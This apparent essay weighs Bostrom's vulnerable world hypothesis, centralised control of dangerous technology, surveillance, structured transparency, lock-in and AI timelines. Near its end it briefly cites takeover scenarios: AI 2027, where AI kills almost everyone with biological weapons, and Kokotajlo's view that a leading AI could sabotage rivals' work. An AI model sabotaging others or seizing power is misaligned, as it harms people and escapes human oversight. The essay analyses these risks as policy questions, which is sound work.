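Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In this condition, which is the present one, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing even crimes that almost everyone condemns. The world also has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true,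 but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He describes four types of vulnerability, and a single power would not remove all of them:

| Vulnerability | Bostrom's example | Would a single power remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction (Type-1) | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make | Only if it also watched everybody closely |
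| Powerful states gain by using a devastating weapon (Type-2a) | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation | Yes, while it stayed united |
| Very many people each do slight harm that adds up to disaster (Type-2b) | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Probably, if it chose to enforce limits |
| A technology has a hidden danger that nobody intends (Type-0) | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | No; it might run the experiment itself |

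Bostrom considers four responses: restricting technology, changing people's motives, extremely effective policing and effective global governance. He thinks stopping all invention would be unrealistic and a catastrophe in itself, though he favours holding back particular lines of research, such as easier ways to enrich uranium.

Changing people's motives would do little to protect against a weapon that anyone could make. Suppose that devastating civilization might take anywhere from one willing person to ten thousand, and that the number required is equally likely to fall in each tenfold step of that range. Halving the number of willing people prevents the disaster only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. The chance of that is at most log₁₀ 2 ÷ 4, or about 7.5%. Bostrom puts the reduction in risk at 5% or 10%.

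That leaves policing and global governance. To show how intensive the policing might have to be, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, a name he intends to sound Orwellian, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone or the police. Bostrom doesn't estimate what the system would really cost, but he calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everybody would cost less than 1% of world output. At that price, monitoring today's population would cost about $1.15 trillion a year, less than half of what governments spend on their armed forces.

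Bostrom also doesn't say whether anyone should build such a surveillance system. He warns that it could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better one. Even a system that its owners kept switched off would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", since someone might later switch it on. However, waiting for a clear danger may leave too little time, because the system would take years to build and a blogger could publish a recipe for mass destruction at any time. Bostrom suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might even reduce the risk of tyranny, if it prevented a worse project begun in panic.

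The global governance Bostrom has in mind need not be democratic. He notes that one superpower would provide it if it were dominant enough to impose order on everyone else in an emergency. A superpower that dominant would already be close to permanent rule.

### Why one undefended weapon could be enough

Some critics of d/acc conclude that a few governments should control the most dangerous technology. They accept that defence works well in some fields, such as encryption, but argue that attackers will choose a weapon nobody can stop. An attacker whose missiles can't get past a country's interceptors, for example, might hide a bomb in a shipping container instead. If ten kinds of weapon are possible and defenders have a 95% chance of being able to cope with each, their chance of coping with all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

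The number of possible attackers matters as much as the number of weapons. If n people or groups can each use a devastating weapon, and each has an independent chance p of doing so in a given year, then:

chance of an attack in one year = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose that p is 0.01%, or one in ten thousand. The danger then grows quickly with the number of actors:

| Actors with the weapon | Chance of an attack in one year | Chance within ten years |
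|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

If a defence stopped 99% of attacks, a thousand actors would be no more dangerous than ten actors facing no defence. Against a weapon with no defence, the only options are to reduce the number of actors or the chance that each will attack. The 0.01% figure is invented, and real attackers are not independent, because one attack may inspire others or frighten governments into preventing more. But if each actor's chance of attacking is above zero, an attack becomes nearly certain with enough actors.

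The critics therefore want a central authority to control access before such weapons become cheap. They expect the United States and China to take over the leading AI projects and use their lead to keep dangerous abilities from everyone else. Other people could still use AI for purposes such as developing medicines, but the authority would first check that the systems refuse to design weapons. This plan makes sense only if weapons that can't be defended against are possible, if the authority's control can stay limited to those weapons, and if the people in control treat everyone else tolerably well.

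### Whether such a weapon is possible

Nobody has yet made a weapon that is cheap, devastating and impossible to defend against. Nuclear weapons are devastating and very hard to stop, but only states have built them. Bostrom points out that a weapon would not have to be as easy to make as the glass-and-battery bomb. If five people with moderate skills could spend a year making a germ that would kill billions, he thinks civilization would probably last only a few years.

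Some groups would be willing to cause a catastrophe. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought nuclear and biological weapons. Aum had trained scientists and plenty of money, and in 1993 its members sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo. But they had used a harmless strain meant for vaccines, and nobody is known to have died. Their nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway two years later killed more than a dozen people. So far, the main protection has been that such weapons are hard to make, and advanced AI could make that much easier.

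The most worrying candidate may be mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. Katarzyna Adamala and colleagues warned in 2024 that immune systems might not recognise these bacteria and that few natural predators could keep them in check, so they might spread through people, animals and plants. They thought making such bacteria was at least a decade away and urged scientists not to try.

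For ordinary contagious diseases, the critics are too pessimistic. A defence can end an outbreak without stopping every infection. In a story Buterin sets in 2042, air filters have already slowed the spread of a new virus. Only about 60% of people wear masks when a pocket air tester detects it and stay home when they are infected, but the outbreak still ends. The critics also argue that an attacker could overwhelm the defence by starting two pandemics at once. That would double the work of making vaccines, but the same air filters would work against both germs if they were airborne.

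Defending against twice as many threats should cost roughly twice as much, or less if some defences work against several threats, so the cost shouldn't rise exponentially, as the critics also claim. The defender's main difficulty is having to cover every threat when the attacker needs to succeed only once. Good defences therefore reduce the number of weapons that can't be defended against, but having them doesn't prove that no such weapons remain.

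### Whether control can stay narrow

Controlling nuclear weapons has taken inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. But the controls have been fairly narrow, and they were possible because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, which few civilians need.

AI has no such permanent bottleneck. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes between controlling the most advanced current models and controlling a fixed level of ability, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox. The most advanced models need ever more computing power, so only a few companies can train them. But once one company has reached a given ability, others can reach it much more cheaply. Toner compares this to a world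 where a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until the traces in the soil of a large plot were enough. Each year, inspectors would have to watch more people and would still miss more of them.

At the rate of improvement Epoch AI estimated for language models, a training run that takes 29,000 chips today would take one chip in about ten years. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace*, nobody can detect misuse or enforce a model's safeguards when terrorists run it on their own computers.

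Control might stay narrow for longer if governments concentrated on materials, because somebody still has to make any virus that a model describes. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, instead of selling the synthesis machines to everyone. The companies could screen orders for dangerous sequences, which would affect laboratories but not the rest of the population. However, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI could redesign known toxins so that screening software often missed them. Even after its makers improved it, the software missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work.

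Officials may also use their powers for purposes other than the intended ones. In 2008 the council in the English town of Poole followed a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in a school's catchment area. It used a surveillance law that ministers had defended as a tool against terrorism and serious crime. A tribunal later ruled the surveillance unlawful, but the family could appeal only because there was a higher authority than the council.

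Narrow control also requires the strongest states to cooperate. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese members of a long-running dialogue discuss whether their governments could coordinate against the misuse of AI by non-state groups. The critics assume the two governments would coordinate. If they didn't, each would have to police the other's territory or tolerate a gap in the system.

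### Whether rulers would treat the powerless well

The critics argue that even a monopoly on the most dangerous weapons might be bearable, because advanced AI would make generosity very cheap. Giving every person in the world $20,000 a year would cost about $164 trillion, which is more than the world produces today, but about 14% of output if the economy grew tenfold and 1.4% if it grew a hundredfold. Even a ruler who cared only slightly about other people might pay that. Bostrom similarly argues in a footnote that a ruler with an obedient AI police force would not need to kill people to stay in power and could easily afford to support them.

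A ruler might not pay for his people's welfare even if it cost him little. Equatorial Guinea's oil wealth could have saved many more children than it did. Rulers may also want obedience, revenge or religious conformity, and AI could make those easier to achieve too. Even a comfortable population would have no way to remove a ruler who changed his mind, or to choose his successor.

The critics answer that several people would share control. Even if only a few of them cared about the public, those few could threaten to use their own devastating weapons against any colleague who tried to stop the payments. This might work, as nuclear weapons protect North Korea from invasion. But the powerless would then be safe only while power stayed divided at the top, so the argument does not show that rule by one person or one government would be bearable. It also requires several rulers to threaten one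 another with weapons that no one can defend against. A few rulers with much to lose are safer than a thousand unknown groups, but one reckless ruler or one false alarm could still cause the catastrophe that the monopoly was meant to prevent.

### When the authority is the danger

The central authority may also cause the danger itself, as Buterin argued, using Covid as an example. He expects that if a superintelligent AI causes a disaster, the people responsible will most likely be in the military, which has a record of taking frightening risks in biology and making mistakes.

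Two past cases give his argument some support. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union had already joined the treaty that bans biological weapons, and its officials blamed contaminated meat. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although an outside panel later said that the scientific evidence alone could not prove it. In both cases the anthrax seems to have come from people with official access, whom a plan for central control would probably have trusted.

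Despite these cases, ten official laboratories would still be safer than a thousand unofficial ones if each were equally likely to cause a disaster. But a government laboratory may hold more dangerous material, work on it every day and hide its accidents. If each of ten laboratories had a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, the yearly chance of at least one disaster would be 9.6%, about the same as for a thousand actors with a 0.01% chance each.

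Buterin also points out that central control is a matter of degree. He regards Bostrom's freedom tag as an extreme case and resistance to public scrutiny in biotechnology as a milder one. Scrutiny helps correct official errors, but it also spreads danger when the information is a recipe for a weapon.

### Preparing before a danger spreads

A new AI ability usually appears first in a few expensive models. Toner calls the period before it becomes widespread an *adaptation buffer*, and she proposes using this time to prepare for dangerous abilities, since people already know what attackers will soon be able to do. Operators of power grids and hospitals could repair their systems with the best models available. Governments could store protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and build factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also presents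 adaptation as a complement to restrictions on what AI can do.

Companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of a dangerous ability, and researchers can lengthen it by predicting the ability earlier. Toner supports both, and objects only to the idea that anyone could hold back an ability indefinitely. In 2025 she thought the buffer for AI that helps novices make known germs had already begun, because OpenAI had said its models were close to being able to do this.

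The buffer has to be at least as long as the preparations. Suppose a defence takes three years to build, forecasters see the danger a year before the first model has the ability, and open models catch up six months after that. People would then be exposed for 18 months. At the 9.5% yearly risk in the earlier example, the chance of an attack during those months is about 14%. Delaying the open models by another year would cut it to about 5%.

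In cyber defence, open models have recently been four to seven months behind the leading models, which is enough time to repair a browser but not to replace the old equipment in a power station. New vaccine factories take years to build, so most preparations in biology would have to begin from a forecast, before any model had the dangerous ability, and politicians seldom spend heavily on a danger that nobody has seen.

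Toner doesn't promise that this approach would work. She would be pessimistic if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years, and she excludes from her argument the danger of AI systems taking over by themselves. Preparation can't help against a weapon with no possible defense. In that case, the buffer only postpones the choice between restricting access permanently and accepting the risk.

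### Inspecting without seeing everything

If some inspection is unavoidable, it might still be possible to limit what the inspectors learn. A dog trained to sniff for bombs can show that a suitcase is safe without revealing what is in it. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to explain *structured transparency*, which means arranging a flow of information so that people learn only what they are supposed to and can use it only for agreed purposes.

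Such a system may need up to five properties:

- Input privacy: whoever processes the information can't read it.
- Output privacy: whoever receives the result can't work out the private information behind it.
- Input verification: the recipient can check that the information is genuine.
- Output verification: the recipient can check that the processing was correct.
- Flow governance: the agreed parties control any change to the rules.

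It is possible to verify something while keeping its details secret. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way for an inspector to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead without learning its design. Neutrons pass through the object onto a set of detectors. Beforehand, the owner secretly gives each detector a starting count, chosen so that a real warhead would bring every detector to the same total. The inspector therefore learns nothing about a real warhead's shape, while a fake produces uneven totals. To keep the owner from adjusting the starting counts to suit a fake, the inspector chooses at random which detectors to use on the object and which to use on a warhead already known to be real. A cheating owner has a one in two chance of escaping detection in each round, and less than a one in a thousand chance of escaping it in all ten rounds of a ten-round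 test.

Software can apply the same principle to other kinds of inspection. Cryptographers can divide control of a database among, say, a court, the legislature and an opposition party, so that nobody can search it unless all of them agree. Trask and colleagues think such software could also let an outside auditor check, without seeing the private data, that the inspectors were following the rules. Drexler, who had rejected universal policing in 1986, suggested the name "structured transparency" for this approach. His *Security without dystopia* (2024) describes systems that would look for signs of bioterrorism or rogue AI while hiding personal details and limiting how many searches officials could make. Bostrom sees no fundamental barrier to surveillance that works well and is somewhat resistant to abuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it.

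False alarms would limit how much privacy such a system could preserve. Suppose one person in a million, or about 8,200 people worldwide, is planning mass destruction, and the software identifies all of them but also wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag 8.2 million innocent people, or a thousand for every plotter. Officers would then have to look into the private lives of everyone it flagged to find out who was dangerous. Even if the error rate fell to one in ten thousand, the software would flag a hundred innocent people for every plotter. The method is much better suited to checking a few hundred data centres or laboratories, where inspectors know what they are looking for.

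The technology also leaves people to decide what officials may search for. Trask and colleagues call these tools "morally agnostic" and warn that someone could use perfectly private data analysis to manipulate people. A dictator could search for dissidents with the same tools that find bomb makers, and dividing control of the software among several people would not stop him if he had appointed them all.

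### Comparing the losses

The choice between central control and distributed defence depends on a comparison of expected losses. Central control is better if:

v × r × C > t × T

Here v is the chance that a cheap weapon with no effective defence will become possible. In that case, r is how much central control would reduce the chance of catastrophe compared with distributed defence, and C is how bad the catastrophe would be. t is how much central control would increase the chance of permanent tyranny, and T is how bad that tyranny would be.

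Suppose that control would cut the chance of catastrophe by 50 percentage points if such a weapon became possible, but would raise the chance of tyranny by 5 points, and that both outcomes are equally bad. Control is then worthwhile if v, the chance that such a weapon becomes possible, is above 10%. If tyranny is three times as bad as the catastrophe, v must be above 30%. If they are equally bad but control is imperfect and cuts the chance of catastrophe by only 10 points, v must be above 50%. Someone who accepted Caplan's guess of a 25% chance of lasting totalitarianism under a single world government would also need v to be above roughly 50%, even if control worked well.

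Researchers can study r by counting the people who could use a weapon and testing how often safeguards fail. The ratio of T to C is largely a moral judgement, and it depends on the catastrophe. Many people would think permanent tyranny worse than the loss of 15% of the population, but fewer would think it worse than extinction. Researchers have only loose analogies for t, because no government has ever had worldwide surveillance.

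Nobody can estimate v, because it depends on weapons nobody has invented and defences nobody has looked for yet. The fact that no black ball has appeared so far is only weak evidence that there are none, partly because future technologies may differ greatly from past ones, and partly because an invention that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it. Bostrom says the case for surveillance and global governance is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable, but he doesn't give a probability.

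Some measures are worth taking under a wide range of guesses. Suppose v is 10%, and screening DNA orders would cut the chance of catastrophe by 1 point if the weapon became possible, while raising the chance of tyranny by 0.01 points. Screening is worthwhile unless tyranny is more than ten times as bad as the catastrophe. If cameras around everyone's neck cut the chance of catastrophe by 50 points in that case but raised the chance of tyranny by 10, they would be worthwhile only if tyranny were less than half as bad as the catastrophe. Bostrom himself suggests it may be prudent to begin with partial measures, such as tracking dangerous materials and checking the background of laboratory staff. He warns that these would protect against only some black balls, and perhaps only for a time.

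## Can defensive technology protect a tyranny?

Defensive technology can protect a tyranny as well as its victims. Encryption that keeps the secret police out of a dissident's phone also keeps foreign spies out of the police's own files.

### Protection against whom

The effect of a defensive technology depends on whom it protects and from whom. Three relationships matter for lock-in. Citizens may need protection from their own state, states from other states, and challengers from a ruling world power. The same technology can spread power in one of these relationships and entrench it in another.

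Strong border defences make a country hard to conquer, which helps to keep power divided among states. But if the country is a dictatorship, they also make it less likely that a foreign army will free its people. The same problem arises when researchers try to make AI models refuse dangerous requests even from users who are good at tricking them. Such refusals protect the public from someone who wants help with a weapon, but a dictator could use the same methods to build an AI censor that his subjects can't fool.

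### How easy defence could freeze the world

William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that if defence becomes so dominant that nobody can take anything by force, whoever holds territory or resources at that point can keep them. Conquest has been an important cause of political change. Castles and trenches made it harder until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill thinks advanced technology could give defenders an extreme and lasting advantage. If they still had that advantage once technology had stopped advancing, no new weapon could overcome it.

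His main example is the settlement of other star systems, which he thinks would more likely than not favour defenders, though he isn't confident. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a collection of his essays, gives the reasons in its footnotes. An attacker would have to travel many light years, probably in plain view, and would know only where the defender's resources had been years earlier. The defender could surround its system with dust, which would cause nuclear explosions when ships hit it at close to the speed of light. It could also threaten to destroy everything worth capturing.

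The original division of the stars would then matter a great deal. If whoever reached a star first could keep it, the groups with the most power at the time would end up with nearly everything, while an auction would favour the richest. MacAskill thinks the stars could be claimed surprisingly soon after AI starts to speed up research. He estimates that the sun's total energy output over a few minutes or hours would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy.

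MacAskill describes easy defence as leading to a stable balance among several owners, not the rule of one power, and leaves open whether that balance would be good or bad overall. He also denies that frozen ownership would itself be lock-in, because ideas could still spread and change how the owners behave. *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary in Forethought's newsletter, goes further and describes "a permanently stable concentration of power". Which description fits depends on how many owners there are at the start. A hundred equal owners who can't conquer one another would keep power divided, but if one country already holds nearly everything, the same defences would make its dominance very hard to reverse.

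Frozen borders would be most dangerous if combined with control at home. MacAskill argues that a country could use AI to lock in its system of government, and that this could last indefinitely if the country kept its share of world power. Strong defences would help it keep that share. Foreign ideas might still get in, but a government that could choose the values of its AI systems, and perhaps of its citizens' children, could make sure that nobody acted on them.

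The argument about space is hard to test, and attacks that need no ships may be a greater threat than it implies. MacAskill imagines the first spacecraft building radio telescopes to receive further instructions. An attacker could try to take over a distant settlement by forging those instructions, so the owner's control would depend on secure codes as well as on distance and dust.

The next essay in the series, *How to make the future better*, suggests delaying large-scale space settlement and resource extraction to keep options open. A delay would be direct prevention, since states would have to agree to it and watch one another's launches. It would give them time to agree on how to divide space fairly before anyone gained possessions there that nobody could take away.

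### Safe abroad and totalitarian at home

MacAskill counts nuclear weapons as favouring defence, because even a much stronger state hesitates to attack a country that can retaliate with them. This deterrence can also protect a tyranny such as North Korea. In 2014 a United Nations commission estimated that the country held between 80,000 and 120,000 political prisoners. No foreign government has tried to free them by force, and an attempt has become far more dangerous since North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

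Rulers without nuclear weapons have been less secure. Saddam Hussein had none when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. Muammar Qaddafi gave up his nuclear programme the same year, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. North Korea's government has cited Libya as a reason not to disarm.

But the bomb can't explain most of the regime's survival. The Kim family had ruled for 58 years before the first nuclear test, with help from China and enough artillery near the border to devastate Seoul. Nuclear weapons also don't keep out ideas. A 2020 law allows the death penalty for distributing South Korean films, which suggests the government still sees foreign culture as a serious threat.

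Foreign intervention accounted for only about 5% of the removals in Svolik's figures, so protection from it may add little to the security of today's dictators. It could add much more to the security of a dictator whom nobody at home can remove. As an illustration, if an ordinary dictatorship has a 4% chance of falling each year, of which 0.2 percentage points come from foreign attack, a perfect defence against such attack would lengthen its expected life from 25 years to about 26. If AI police reduced the domestic risk to 0.1% a year, the same defence would lengthen the regime's expected life from about 333 years to 1,000.

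### Surveillance and the survival of regimes

Governments usually present surveillance as protection. China's police, for example, buy much of their facial-recognition software through programmes with names such as the Peaceful City Project. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence of what this technology does. It matches news reports of 9,267 episodes of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with 28,023 contracts between facial-recognition companies and police or other security agencies.

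Local governments bought more of the technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much figures vary), purchases in the next three months rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

Finding out whether the technology worked was harder, because the police bought most where they already had trouble. Beraja and colleagues solved part of this problem by using the weather. When there was unrest elsewhere in China, local conditions such as rain and thunder helped to predict whether it would also break out in a particular place. They found that weather that favoured unrest had less effect where the police had more facial recognition, with an increase of one standard deviation in the technology reducing the effect by a quarter. Where the police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by half, but cameras without the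 software made no clear difference. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference either, so the result probably isn't just a sign of richer or better-run local government.

Unlike the weather, the amount of technology in each place was not random, so some other difference between the places might explain part of the result. The estimate of a quarter is also fairly uncertain, because it was statistically significant at the usual level in only two of four versions of the analysis and at a looser level in the others. About a quarter of the episodes were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as threats of a boycott. None of the episodes came close to overthrowing the government, and the researchers do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

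Two of their other findings bear more directly on lock-in. Police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying the technology, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a small step towards a police force that needs fewer people who might refuse an order. The contracts also helped the industry. Companies that won one after a period of unrest had released about 49% more software products two years later, including products for ordinary businesses, and became three times as likely to start exporting. As 80,000 Hours points out, a government that wants to entrench itself can buy, copy or steal the technology instead of inventing it.

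It is less clear whether digital surveillance makes whole regimes last longer. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) compared dictatorships around the world and found that those that relied more on digital repression, such as online censorship and surveillance, had a lower risk of protest. They also tortured and imprisoned more people, which suggests that the new tools help governments find victims rather than replace the old methods. Regimes that used more digital repression lasted slightly longer, but the difference could have been due to chance. The data covered relatively few years, so a real effect on survival might not have shown up yet.

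Democracy Digest, citing the same three researchers, reports that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 but has lasted nearly 25 since then. Digital tools spread in the second period, but coups had also become less common. Many weak dictatorships had collapsed around the end of the Cold War too, so the ones that remained may have been stronger to begin with.

*Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2022) explains that such comparisons are difficult because governments and their opponents each try to anticipate the other's actions. A government that expects a revolt spends more on surveillance, so heavy surveillance can be a sign of weakness. Its opponents may then stay at home because they expect to be caught, so a lack of protest may mean that surveillance works or that few people wanted to protest. The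 evidence that surveillance reduces protest is fairly good, while the evidence that it prolongs regimes is still weak. But protest has become the most frequent threat to dictators, according to Frantz and colleagues, so a tool that suppresses it should matter more now than it would have when most dictators fell to coups.

### When a shield makes war more likely

A shield can also embolden its owner or frighten a rival into attacking first. Missile defence is the standard example. Suppose two rivals have 1,000 nuclear warheads each, and one builds interceptors able to stop 100. If it waits to be attacked, 900 warheads get through. If it strikes first and destroys 90% of its rival's warheads, the rival has only 100 left to retaliate with, and the interceptors can stop them all. A limited shield is therefore valuable mainly to a country that strikes first.

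The rival can make the same calculation. It might build more missiles, prepare to launch them at the first warning, or attack before the shield is finished. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this reasoning in 1972, when they signed a treaty that strictly limited their missile defences. In 1983 President Reagan proposed a much larger shield and admitted that it could look aggressive if combined with offensive weapons. The Soviet leader Yuri Andropov called the plan an attempt to disarm his country.

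The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. In 2018, Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, including some designed to get around American defences, and described them as Russia's response to the withdrawal. In 2025, China and Russia jointly called Trump's plan for a national missile shield "deeply destabilizing". Both governments had other reasons to expand their arsenals, so their statements do not prove that missile defence caused the expansion.

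No country has started a nuclear war because of a shield, perhaps because no shield has been reliable enough for a leader to risk his capital on it. Defences can also calm a conflict. Supporters of Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down short-range rockets, argue that it has sometimes let the government tolerate an attack that would otherwise have led to an invasion.

North Korea offers mixed evidence for the idea that security makes states more aggressive. In 2010, after two nuclear tests, it shelled a South Korean island, and an international investigation concluded that North Korea had sunk a South Korean warship. But it had sent commandos to kill South Korea's president in 1968 and bombed an airliner in 1987, long before it had nuclear weapons.

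The effect of missile defence on lock-in depends mostly on who gets it. A small country that only wants to be left alone can use it to resist threats. But if a power already leads in wealth and AI, reliable missile defence could remove its rivals' last deterrent.

### Six technologies in three relations

The table shows how six technologies would probably affect each relation. "Spreads" means the technology helps the weaker side keep some power, and "entrenches" means it helps the stronger side.

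| Technology | Citizens against their state | States against other states | Challengers against a ruling world power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Spreads, if people can install it | Mixed; it protects every government's secrets, including a tyranny's | Spreads, unless the ruler controls the challengers' devices |
| Air filtering | Little effect | Spreads, by weakening biological threats | Spreads slightly, for the same reason |
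| Missile defence | Entrenches, by making foreign help less likely | Spreads if weak states have it; entrenches if a leading power does | Entrenches, by defeating the challengers' missiles |
| Drones | Mostly entrenches, because the state can buy more of them and needs fewer soldiers | Spreads, by making invasion costly | Entrenches, if the ruler controls the factories |
| Surveillance for biosecurity | Entrenches if it tracks individuals; little effect if it only tests sewage | Spreads, by giving every state warning of an attack | Entrenches, by giving the ruler a worldwide network |
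| Local energy | Spreads slightly, because the state can't easily cut people off | Spreads, but also protects tyrannies from fuel embargoes | Spreads slightly, by helping challengers live off the ruler's grid |

Drones are the clearest example of a defensive technology that can also help an aggressor or a tyranny. They helped Ukraine resist a larger invader, yet *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists drone swarms among the destructive technologies that AI might bring. In Myanmar, rebels who took up arms after the 2021 coup used cheap commercial drones to bomb army posts. The army later bought many drones and jamming devices and regained much of the advantage. A rebel group can surprise a government with a new weapon, but in a long conflict the government usually has more money and better access to factories.

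Whether a government can use biosecurity surveillance to repress people depends on what the surveillance records. During the pandemic, people in China needed a green code on their phones to travel or enter public buildings. In June 2022 officials in the city of Zhengzhou gave red codes to 1,317 customers of rural banks that had frozen their deposits, which stopped many of them from travelling to the city to protest. After a public outcry the authorities punished five officials. Testing a district's sewage can also reveal an outbreak, but officials can't use the results to stop a particular person from travelling.

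### Whether openness solves the problem

Buterin replies that defence must be open to everyone. People should be able to obtain defensive tools, inspect them and use them without a ruler's permission.

This is a good answer for the relation between citizens and their state. A dictator can usually pay for secure communications, clean air and backup power whether or not anyone publishes the designs. His subjects often can't, so publication helps them more than it helps him. A government also has a harder time hiding spyware in a tool that people can inspect.

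However, the developer of a tool that is open to everyone can't keep tyrants from using it. A government can also ban its citizens from using the tool, and many people won't use one even when they get it free, as the experiment with students in Beijing showed.

Openness helps less when a defence is expensive to build. Reagan offered to share his missile shield with the Soviet Union, but Gorbachev did not believe him. Even a sincere offer would have given the Soviets only the designs, and they would still have had to pay for the interceptors and satellites. In such cases, a treaty that limits everyone's shields may protect more people than publishing the plans.

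Openness also doesn't prevent borders and property from becoming fixed. If everyone in the world received perfect defences on the same day, a country that already owned half the world's resources would keep them, and a dictator who had already disarmed his people would be safe from every foreign army. Defences small enough for a person or a village to own would help most, because they could weaken his control over his subjects even as other technology secured his borders. But his subjects would have to get them before he could search every home.

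## How do short timelines and permanence change the comparison?

Short timelines favour direct prevention, because many defences would arrive too late. But avoiding lock-in means keeping the danger low for centuries, and few treaties last that long, so permanence favours defensive technology.

### The timing objection

The criticism of his 2023 essay that Buterin found most compelling came from the AI safety community. The critics said his programme would make sense if strong AI were half a century away, but AGI may be three years away, with superintelligence three years after that, which is too little time to build everything he wanted. They argued that governments would also have to slow down the dangerous technology, and Buterin admitted that his essay had no specific plan for that.

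In 2025 he replied that he would accept some restrictions to gain time. He regards both liability rules and the hardware pause as stopgaps, so people would have to use that time to build something more stable, and he proposes defences against hacking, engineered disease and mass persuasion. He thinks even a year or two could matter, since a year of "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

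That ratio seems far too high. Covid vaccines, probably the best recent example of wartime mode, were developed only about four times as fast as the previous record holder, a mumps vaccine from the 1960s. Many schools and offices didn't upgrade their ventilation during the same emergency.

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, is a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027 and, in one ending, kills almost everybody with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) argues that the scenario speeds up only the attacker. If the best AI can cover forests with factories by 2030, the second-best AI should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters. He suggests that better air might cut the spread of a disease fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune systems 1.5-fold. Together these would cut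 it 18-fold, which he thinks would stop even measles. He concedes that many such measures are unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world, but he expects fast AI to speed up defence too, unless one actor gets very far ahead.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that longer timelines would leave more room for defences, but he expects one actor to be far ahead. He thinks a six-month lead would probably be too much to overcome, and that the leading AI could sabotage its rivals' work. Tom Davidson, who helped write Forethought's plan against coups, replied in the same discussion that a takeover and building physical infrastructure would both take years, so defenders six months behind might still cope. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why, if defensive AI tends to stay ahead, nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of delusions encouraged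 by chatbots.

Yudkowsky's example shows that people may not build a defence even when they can. And if Kokotajlo is right about leads, the number of years of warning matters less than who has the best AI during them, so even ten years would help little if one project were far ahead throughout.

### How soon AI may arrive and how long defences take

Forecasts of AI progress differ by decades. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI system building its own successor without human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, according to the technology site The Decoder. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert, however, expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The institute used a demanding definition of AGI, which required the AI to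 beat nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical job. It has also said that its experts seem to be underestimating progress.

The philosopher Toby Ord told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in July 2026 that AGI could easily be more than a decade away, and that self-improving AI probably won't cause explosive progress. One reason for doubt is that models still do poorly at messy, real-world work. Wiblin considers the gap between tidy and messy tasks one of the four biggest open questions in the debate. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to be confident of a date, and that people should plan for a wide range.

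Two examples show how long defences can take to develop and deploy. NIST began looking for quantum-resistant codes in 2016 and published them in 2024. The US government aims to move its own systems to such codes by 2035, 19 years after the search began. Clean indoor air could take about as long. In 2023 ASHRAE, an American society of ventilation engineers, wrote a standard for controlling airborne infection in about six months. But ventilation equipment often lasts around twenty years, so if owners upgraded only when it wore out, about half of buildings would meet the standard after ten years.

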